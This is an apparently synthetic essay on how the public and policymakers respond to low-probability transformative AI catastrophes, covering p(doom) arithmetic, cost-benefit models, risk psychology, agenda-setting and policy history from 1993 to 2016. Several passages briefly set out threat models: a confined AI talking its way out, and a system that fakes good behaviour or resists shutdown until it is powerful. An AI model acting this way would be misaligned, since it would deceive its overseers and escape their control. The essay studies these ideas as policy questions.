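# Public and Policymaker Views of Low-Probability Transformative AI Scenarios

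## When an unlikely event counts as a policy problem

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives, some expect it to end in human extinction, and many think both outcomes are possible. Their estimates of the chance of disaster range from well under 1% to near certainty. Governments must decide whether to work on such a risk or leave it alone, and its estimated probability does not settle the question. They spend heavily to guard against some unlikely dangers while ignoring others that are more likely. Economists, psychologists and political scientists offer partly conflicting explanations for this pattern.

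### The vocabulary

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving AI drives change too fast for humans to predict or control. These need not arrive together. AI might transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many tasks, and AGI might arrive without a singularity if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

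An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a permanent dystopian society as an example of the latter. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that a disaster doesn't count as existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. This is why the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures they use, can put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. "Catastrophic risk" is a wider term, which in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes harm on the scale of several million deaths, so a poll about catastrophe doesn't measure the same thing as a poll about extinction.

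Doubts about AGI are not enough to rule out an existential threat from AI. A central argument of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI could threaten human existence without meeting the definition of human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence.

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as based on individual experts' assessments. Unlike a valve's failure rate, it does not come from counting failures. The term also doesn't specify a time frame, so two people who both answer "10%" may be thinking of different periods.

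### Two probabilities inside one number

Public debate often runs together the chance that transformative AI arrives by some date and the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, the overall figure is their product:

chance of catastrophe = chance of arrival × chance of catastrophe given arrival

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while another gives 10% and 50%. Both have a p(doom) of 5%, but they disagree about how soon the technology will arrive and how dangerous it would be. The first thinks it is quite likely to come soon and that people will probably manage it. The second thinks it is probably a long way off, but that catastrophe is as likely as not if it comes.

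The two forecasters would respond differently to new evidence. If both become certain that transformative AI will exist by 2050, but learn nothing new about its safety, the first forecaster's estimate rises from 5% to 10% and the second's from 5% to 50%. An argument about how fast AI is improving can therefore alarm one sceptic while barely changing another's estimate. Proof that such systems are controllable would reduce both estimates from 5% to zero, but only the first forecaster would consider the proof urgent.

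Published estimates also combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance of catastrophe if it does. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord's 10% for AI over the next century combines a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it comes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that plans and outperforms humans in important domains. He put the overall existential risk from such systems by then at more than 10%, which implies a conditional risk somewhat above 15%. Carlsmith was more confident than Ord about arrival, and over a shorter period.

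The time period a probability covers also affects how large it looks. If the risk is the same in every decade, 10% per century is about 1% per decade, and a newspaper could truthfully report either figure. Assuming constant risk is convenient but perhaps wrong for AI, since the most dangerous years may be more than a decade away.

### The arithmetic of expected loss

Economists usually compare an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. US agencies convert expected deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure for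 analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Take a 0.1% risk of human extinction, and count only the roughly 340 million people who live in the United States:

- 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000 expected deaths
- 340,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

This comes to $14,200 per resident. Using the 2012 value of a life, the total would be about $3.1 trillion. The valuation therefore matters much less than the probability, because experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

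The probability of a disaster multiplied by the value of what would be lost gives the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend may be lower, because money may remove only part of the risk or none of it. The economist Charles Jones estimates this amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a 1% risk and a life valued at $10 million, which gives $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per head. He then assumes that only half of the risk can be removed, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. At a risk of 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

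With the worked example's 0.1% probability and Jones's other baseline values unchanged, the same equation gives optimal spending of zero. The cut-off is about 0.25%, below which even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones says society should not invest when the risk is low and spending is ineffective, though in most of his simulations at least 1% of GDP a year is justified. On this reasoning, the decision depends heavily on both the probability and how effectively spending reduces the risk, though the second gets far less public attention.

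At higher risks, the amounts that models justify spending no longer resemble ordinary policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calculates that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Shulman and Thornley stress that none of these calculations depends on counting future generations. They combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century. From that, they estimate a roughly 1% chance that an average living American dies in one within the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied only to people now alive, already justifies much more spending than governments undertake. Their inputs can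 be challenged, and it is disputed whether anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably, but agencies use the same method to evaluate guard rails.

### Pascal's mugging

Many people accept this arithmetic for guard rails but reject it for the end of the world. Some think the probability is wrong. Others object to multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, an objection known as "Pascal's mugging". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its best-known form two years later. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger offers a larger reward. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, the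 mugger need only promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. As long as the stakes have no upper limit, any probability above zero is enough to make a consistent maximiser of expected value hand over the wallet.

Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet when a mugger promises him an enormous reward for it, but there is less agreement about why. One answer is to cap how good or bad any outcome can count, but then near the cap it hardly matters whether a disaster kills a vast population or one twice as large. Another is to hold that the probability of a promise shrinks at least as fast as its size grows, which is sensible for muggers but harder to justify for physical hazards. A third is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, and the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000. But under that threshold, a 1% risk disappears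 if it is divided into 200 separate risks of one in 20,000. Thresholds also suit individuals better than states. Sunstein (2002) observes in *Probability Neglect* that a single person may well ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000. The same risk deserves a regulator's attention when 200 million people face it, because it amounts to 400 expected deaths.

A 0.1% risk is ten times Buffon's threshold, and the $4.8 trillion figure above is based on a finite loss, so on those terms the case for acting on AI risk is not a Pascal's mugging. It starts to resemble one when the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future. Their number has no obvious limit, so even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would outweigh any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots" and that a democratic government could not act on it, since most voters have only limited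 concern for whether future generations exist. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion will see the whole subject as a Pascal's mugging, while someone who puts it at 5% will find the comparison absurd, even if they agree on how to respond to such a mugging.

Another response to tiny probabilities is to try to measure them. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent accepted that there were good arguments for thinking a hypothetical extinction risk small or zero, but still urged research to quantify unlikely but conceivable outcomes. Like Kent, the philosopher Huw Price did not need to assume that disaster is probable when he complained in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people who dismiss extinction risk from AI overlook general lessons of risk management.

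### How people weigh small probabilities

Outside seminar rooms few people multiply. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spent years measuring what they do instead. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly, on a computer, between gambles and sure amounts, until the choices showed which sure amount each student treated as equal to each gamble. From this they estimated a decision weight, the influence that a stated probability has on a choice. For losses the formula is

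w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

At p = 0.01, the numerator is 0.0417 and the denominator is 1.035 raised to the power 1/0.69, or 1.051. The weight is therefore about 0.040, meaning that people choose as if a 1% chance of loss were 4%. For gains, the exponent is 0.61 and the weight is about 5.5%, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. The same formula gives a 10% chance of loss a weight of 17% and a 50% chance a weight of 45%. Raising the stated risk from 1% to 10% therefore only about quadruples its weight.

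The formula fits well between 5% and 95%, so using it at 1% is an extrapolation, and the raw answers at that probability are inconsistent. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent sure loss was $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss.

An average answer can also hide two different groups of people. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Mean bids stayed near the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The split persisted over 50 rounds when the researchers repeated the auction with a $40 loss. If half of a population gives a 1% risk no weight and the other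 half treats it as 8%, the average is 4%, which matches neither group's view. McClelland and colleagues found the same division in field evidence, where people appear either to dismiss unlikely hazards or to worry too much about them.

Nobody knows the odds of transformative AI scenarios. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, a large-stakes insurance experiment, tested how people respond to exact and vague probabilities. Many participants paid nothing for insurance in either case, but fewer did so when the probabilities were vague, and the rest offered more. If this carries over to AI, uncertainty about the odds should raise concern, whereas a sceptic who calls the numbers guesswork might expect it to lower concern.

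Money is a mild subject. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared it with outcomes that stir feeling. In the experiment that matters most here, they asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock:

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% |
|---|---|---|
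| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, payments rose 18-fold for the penalty but less than 50% for the shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is.

Sunstein's own test was less clear-cut. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. When the question only mentioned cancer, the mean answer was $71 for the lower risk and $194 for the higher one. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the means were $133 and $241. The proportional rise was smaller in the vivid version, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger support comes from experiments he reviews on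 radioactive waste, which outrages people, and radon gas, which does not. Outrage affected how threatened people felt nearly as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

People find a small probability hard to judge when they see it alone, for reasons that have little to do with emotion. In one study Sunstein cites, separate groups considered a risk of one in 100,000 and a risk of one in ten million, and on average they were willing to pay the same amount for insurance. Someone who sees a single p(doom) estimate in a headline also has no other probability to compare it with.

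### From condition to problem

Private worry alone does not put an issue before a legislature. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport issues reached the US federal agenda, distinguishes conditions from problems. People put up with conditions, such as bad weather. A condition becomes a problem when they come to believe they should do something about it. Kingdon thought officials usually learn of problems when an indicator such as the unemployment rate changes, when they receive complaints about a programme they already run, or when a sudden, visible "focusing event" pushes an issue onto the agenda. Even then, little happens unless a workable proposal already exists and the political mood allows it.

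By this account, p(doom) is a weak indicator. No statistical office compiles it and it has no agreed unit or date, so a senator can always counter one expert's figure with another's. Focusing events are more likely to make the risk a policy problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, included events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later. A minor accident with an AI system could qualify if people saw it as a sign that something worse could happen.

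Such events influence people through memory. After an earthquake, Sunstein notes, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply and then declines steadily as the memory fades. The mechanism is the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can lead to caution as well as panic. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein writes that reminders of past mishaps make people much readier to take precautions. Officials have their own reason to act after a scare. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an "action bias", which is strongest where the people acting can obtain credit for their response. Officials can claim credit more easily for responding to a danger the public has just seen than for preventing a disaster that never came.

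Rare global catastrophes offer no such examples. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, many people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery, but societies can see the stock shrinking and learn to act together. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued that this learning fails with rare catastrophes, for three main reasons. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", the reverse of the earthquake effect, which leads people to treat a danger as absent because they can recall no case of it. The second is mass numbing, which means that concern fails to grow with the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. The third is underdeterrence, which means that the threat of later lawsuits or punishment restrains nobody if no court would survive the disaster.

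He argues for acting in advance because society cannot learn from experience in these cases. He considers uncertainty alone a weaker argument, since many uncertain risks allow a society to try something, fail and correct itself. He also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, so fear of one disaster does not justify abandoning analysis.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful comparison. Jones calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He does not claim that this was the right amount. But hospitals were filling when people made those choices, and they might have given up almost nothing for an equal risk that had not yet made anyone sick.

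### Predictions for a risk with no past cases

The estimated probability of an event that has never happened depends on what one counts as a trial. Laplace's law of succession puts the chance of a first occurrence after n uneventful trials at 1/(n + 2). If each century is a trial, a hundred centuries without human extinction imply about a 1% chance of extinction in the next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives an estimate of at most this size as the naive one, but counters that people could now cause extinction in new ways, including through AI. Because past centuries had no advanced AI, humanity's survival through them is poor evidence about a century that has it.

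The theories make different predictions about how much people will react to such a risk and whether a revised estimate will change their reaction.

| Approach | Reaction to a risk with no past cases | Effect of raising the estimate from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Spend wherever a measure saves more than it costs | Ten times the expected loss |
| Probability weighting (Tversky and Kahneman) | Too much concern, once someone states the odds | About four times the weight |
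| Two-way split (McClelland and colleagues) | Some people dismiss it, others overpay | Large for people who had treated the risk as zero, modest for the rest |
| Probability neglect (Sunstein) | Strong if the outcome is vivid | Little, once feelings run high |
| Agenda-setting (Kingdon) | Remains a condition until an event or a trusted indicator appears | Little, unless officials accept the number as an indicator |
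| Uncommons (Wiener) | Public neglect, with experts more worried than the public | More among experts than among the public |

The clearest conflict is between the overreaction Sunstein describes and the neglect Wiener describes, but it may be smaller than it looks because the people they describe are in different situations. Sunstein's participants had just read about a painful cancer or imagined a shock, while nothing has brought the catastrophe to mind for Wiener's public. Decades of films have also given people vivid images of machines destroying humanity, though no real case exists, so people could show alarm about AI when someone else raises the subject but never raise it themselves.

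A prompted poll question, which names a risk for respondents, puts them in the first situation, while an unprompted one, which asks them to name risks themselves, leaves them in the second. If both theories hold, prompted questions should show widespread fear of AI catastrophe, and unprompted questions should show low salience, meaning that people seldom think about the issue. Ordinary polls don't test whether the probability matters. To test that, pollsters would need to describe the same catastrophe to separate groups, give each group a different probability, and compare their answers.

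## From the singularity to official reports, 1993 to 2022

The idea of a technological singularity had an official audience from the start. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented it in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The White House published its view in 2016, and the British government took a different one in 2021. Officials can set such a danger aside by calling it unlikely, calling it distant, or saying that no known policy would help. Their reason matters because officials who think the danger is distant should reassess it as the date approaches, while those who think it has no known remedy have a reason to fund research.

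### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a single computer, a large network that might "wake up", people merging their thinking with machines, or biologists improving the brain. He expected the resulting intelligence to do research faster than people can, including research on how to build a more intelligent successor.

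Vinge's main doubt was whether the singularity was possible at all. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years, but a few suspected that the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak, in which case the singularity might never come. If it was possible, Vinge thought nothing would stop it. Automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Confining the machine would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. Strict built-in rules would make it less capable than rival machines without them. He thought governments could have some influence over the starting conditions, but no more than that.

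Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He also cited two people who did not consider human extinction a remote possibility. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% or more, while Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy had standing in Washington as well. He had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, as Karin (2000), a supercomputing director, noted in a reply to him.

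Kurzweil answered Joy before Congress in April 2003, when the House Science Committee held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society while considering a bill to fund the field. According to the summary *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the committee's chairman stressed that nanotechnology's future was hard to predict, but wanted the best possible assessment of its environmental and health risks. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology was not a single field that anyone could simply relinquish. He reminded the committee that life expectancy had been 37 years in 1800, and said there was a moral imperative to continue.

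A law that Congress passed in November 2003 requires the federal nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. Two years later Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted the singularity for 2045 and was much more optimistic about it than Vinge had been.

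### The singularity in a congressional study

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) included a short passage headed "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", based on Kurzweil's book. One staff economist, Joseph Kennedy, wrote the study, and it came out under the name of the committee's ranking Republican, so it was not a finding by Congress. Kennedy took a federal official's list of four generations of nanotechnology products, from transparent sunscreen to molecular devices around 2015 to 2020, and added the singularity as a possible fifth.

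Kennedy explained the singularity by saying that every exponential curve reaches a point where the growth rate becomes almost infinite, which is a common mistake. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx, it rises by the same percentage every year and stays finite on every date. To become infinite on some date T, x has to grow faster than in proportion to its size, as it does when dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(k(T − t)). The steady improvement of computer chips is ordinary exponential growth. The faster kind could come only from better AI speeding up the development of better AI, which Kennedy did list among the assumptions of believers in the singularity.

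He didn't say whether he believed in it. He expected science to keep advancing faster than predicted while daily life changed more slowly, since firms had taken over a decade to go from replacing their typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet.

In his reply to Joy, he considered each fear separately. He said "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes all matter, was widely discredited because nobody knew how to build such machines and they had no clear source of energy. He agreed that society would have to address engineered pathogens. On machines more intelligent than people, he thought Joy was probably right about where technology was going but probably wrong about the harm. He argued that the benefits of technology had vastly outweighed its dangers in the past, and that societies had eventually found ways to manage even the worst dangers. He also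 saw no way to avoid the risk without giving up everything that greater automation promised.

Kennedy thus accepted a substantial chance that such machines would arrive, but argued from history that they were less likely to cause a catastrophe. He expected any product that caused severe harm to attract attention quickly, and society to then correct it. Wiener, writing later about rare global catastrophes, argued that this kind of learning fails when the first accident leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

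Despite Joy's essay, Kennedy also found "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term existential threats. Officials were discussing whether nanoparticles damage health and how much say the public should have. Nanoparticles had already become a policy problem in Kingdon's sense, because they had animal studies, responsible agencies and a research budget of about $35 million a year.

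### Posner's cost-benefit test

The most serious early attempt to put remote disasters through ordinary policy analysis came from Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. His *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) examined asteroid strikes, accidents in particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review, sets out the method. Posner often had no reliable probability to start from, so he turned the usual calculation round and asked what probability current spending implies:

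implied annual probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens

The world was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids.

| Asteroid | Deaths | Posner's loss | Implied annual probability | Estimated annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Everyone | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 to 100 million |
| 2 km | 1.5 billion | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |

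Spending on the larger asteroid looked about right, but people behaved as if the smaller one were about 3,000 times less likely than astronomers thought. Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

Oddly, killing everyone costs a fifth as much in the table as killing a quarter of the population. Posner valued a life at $2 million in the second row but only $50,000 in the first, because he cut the value of life steeply for probabilities below one in a million. Parson calls this Posner's strangest proposal and finds none of his three arguments for it persuasive. It would greatly reduce the weight given to any danger that officials already consider very improbable, since the low probability counts once in the multiplication and again in the value of a life.

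Parson also objects that Posner's rule ignores how effectively spending reduces the risk. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability according to P = kE^(−a), where a measures how effective the spending is. The best policy minimizes the total of spending and expected loss, E + L × P. At that minimum, E/L equals a × P, whereas Posner's rule treats it as equal to P, so the rule is right only when a = 1. If a is 0.1, the right amount to spend is a tenth of what the rule suggests, and if nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero however large the risk is.

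The only evident way to limit the risk from particle accelerators was to close them or sharply restrict the research, and Posner's result depended almost entirely on which probability estimate he used. If the annual risk of destroying the Earth was one in ten million, the Brookhaven collider's $400 million net benefit became a $100 million loss. At one in 500 million a year, the upper limit that a team at the European laboratory CERN had calculated, the risk cost only $10 million and the collider was worth building.

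Posner never applied the test to AI. Parson reports that he set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, but he did not think them absurd. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes him expecting robots with more than human intelligence within "decades, not centuries", and suggesting that people might turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". According to Slate's *Risky Business*, he imagined such robots killing people, enslaving them or keeping them in zoos. In *Catastrophe*, the investor who blogs as Peter (2005) praised the treatment of improbable disasters in Posner's book but was disappointed that it gave so little attention to AI. Setting AI aside as a distant threat is hard to reconcile with Posner's own argument that officials neglect dangers they don't expect to meet soon.

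An official probability estimate did not guarantee action either. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gave the example of the 2005 New Orleans flood. The Army Corps of Engineers, the responsible agency, had put the annual probability of such a flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over thirty years.

### How far the early advocates relied on tiny chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was the first organisation to make AI catastrophe its main concern. Its published case was less simple than the bet on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome that its critics often described.

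In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that a superintelligent system could threaten people out of indifference rather than malice. Human survival needs resources such as energy, and a system pursuing almost any goal might find other uses for them. It might also imitate good behaviour until it was powerful enough to stop. The change could be sudden if software is the bottleneck, because plenty of fast hardware would already exist when somebody found the right program. They doubted that a restrictive treaty would work, since they thought it would be hard to enforce, and proposed research on "Friendly AI", meaning systems that keep their good intentions as they improve themselves.

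The paper gives no probability. It concedes that nobody can have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within a few decades, but argues that the large stakes and uncertain timing justify allowing for the possibility. A reader could accept this argument whether they put the probability at 1% or 50%.

Yudkowsky (2006) had meanwhile tried to explain why so few people were worried. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft of his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied standard findings from psychology to human extinction. Like Wiener after him, he pointed out that nobody can remember an extinction. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, and extinction could come from any of several causes. They also look to each other for guidance. In a well-known experiment, 75% of people alone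 in a room reported smoke coming under the door, but only 10% did when two others in the room deliberately ignored it. Someone who asks why nobody else is alarmed about a risk may likewise be taking other people's calm as a sign of safety.

Much of the chapter is about overconfidence. In one study people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside the range 42.6% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert puts a risk at a million to one without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like twenty to one. He doubted that experts could justify figures that small and, contrary to the usual picture of the institute, was not asking anyone to act on a minute probability.

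The same evidence undermines confident predictions of AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once given a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, which he now considered "complete gibberish". He also warned readers against diagnosing their opponents' biases instead of answering their arguments. He noted that no one had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal’s wager fallacy fallacy*, objected to people who rejected an argument merely because it resembled Pascal's wager, without looking at the probability in it. He returned to the point in an undated forum thread, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, promising to disown any case for MIRI that gave it no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. The dispute was over a recorded talk that multiplied four estimates:

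- Someone eventually builds AI: 80%
- AI without safeguards kills everyone: 80%
- People manage to build the safeguards: 40%
- Current work is the reason they manage it: 30%

The product is 7.7%, which the talk gave as 7%. Yudkowsky did not endorse every figure, but said that sane people act on chances of that size whenever they start an internet company.

A critic in the thread attacked the last estimate, arguing that the calculation works only if a donor is 30% confident that humanity lives if this organisation gets the money and dies if it doesn't. At 0.1% confidence, the product falls to about 1 in 3,900, below Yudkowsky's own limit. Yudkowsky replied that each extra dollar has a tiny effect in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, and that the comparison with Pascal would be fair only if the whole route to survival were that unlikely. Another forum discussion, *People neglect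 small probability events*, includes the broader complaint that people have no rational way to reject a worst-case prediction once its scale is supposed to make up for its low probability.

The early case for taking the danger seriously therefore did not depend on tiny chances, since its supporters thought catastrophe fairly likely without safeguards. The case for giving to one small institute was more open to the objection that it relied on tiny chances. It also relied heavily on vast stakes. Yudkowsky argued in the same thread that existential risk outranks every other charitable cause because of the value of future galaxies, which is the part of the argument closest to Pascal's mugging.

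### The AI researchers' panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the professional society of AI researchers, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field. It asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties and to consider whether guidelines or policies were needed. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California site where biologists had discussed the hazards of gene splicing in 1975.

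*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel's subgroup on these fears suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. No other expert or official document of the period comes as close to dismissing the risk as improbable.

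The panel's report doesn't estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion, and its reasons for reassurance are mostly about the speed of progress. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI with gene splicing, where a sudden advance had led biologists to halt their own experiments. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers found the pace rather disappointing. Some panellists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly, to improve understanding of how likely one was. It is hard to see how the panel could confidently reassure the public about a probability that its own members thought needed study. The panel's nearer-term concerns have held up better. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use machine learning to build more capable malware, and recommended defensive research before anyone tried.

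In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no urgency and that warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear, thanks to neural networks whose success most of the field had not predicted. Philosophers' arguments about the stakes had not persuaded them. Selman now thought the obstacle was that researchers disagreed on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could contain a dangerous experiment, but it would be much harder to restrict techniques such as face recognition that have many ordinary uses. He favoured building safeguards into the systems themselves.

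### Superintelligence becomes a public controversy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that it might cooperate until it no longer had to. The book has a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, but gives no overall probability of it. The Economist ended its review by granting that the implications "deserve hard thinking", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

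Celebrities brought the idea to many more people than the book did. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in a British newspaper in May 2014 that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. That December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat but, like Hawking, gave no numerical probability. Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight.

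In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk and both chairs of the AAAI panel. The letter was much milder than the headlines. It called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial and to ensure that they do what people want, and it never mentioned extinction. Researchers who thought catastrophe very unlikely could still sign it, which helps explain why so many people did and makes the signatures poor evidence that the field had accepted Bostrom's conclusions.

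Musk then gave the institute $10 million for safety research. If that had been the world's entire annual spending on the problem, Posner's formula, with his lower loss figure of $600 trillion, would imply an annual probability of 1 in 60 million. Almost nobody on either side of the debate would have defended a probability that low.

Objections came quickly, and many concerned timing. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, ridiculed the warnings. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the nineteenth-century machine breakers, to "alarmists" about artificial intelligence, and singled out Musk and Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded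 that neither man was personally a Luddite, but argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, and so erode support for research that would raise productivity and wages. His argument concerns the effects of talking about the risk, and it would have some force even if the risk were real.

### The White House report and Obama's interview

In October 2016, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The committee described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility of human extinction, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

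One reason was that the committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The same report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The two statements are compatible, since 2040 was 24 years away, but "at least decades" sounds much more reassuring.

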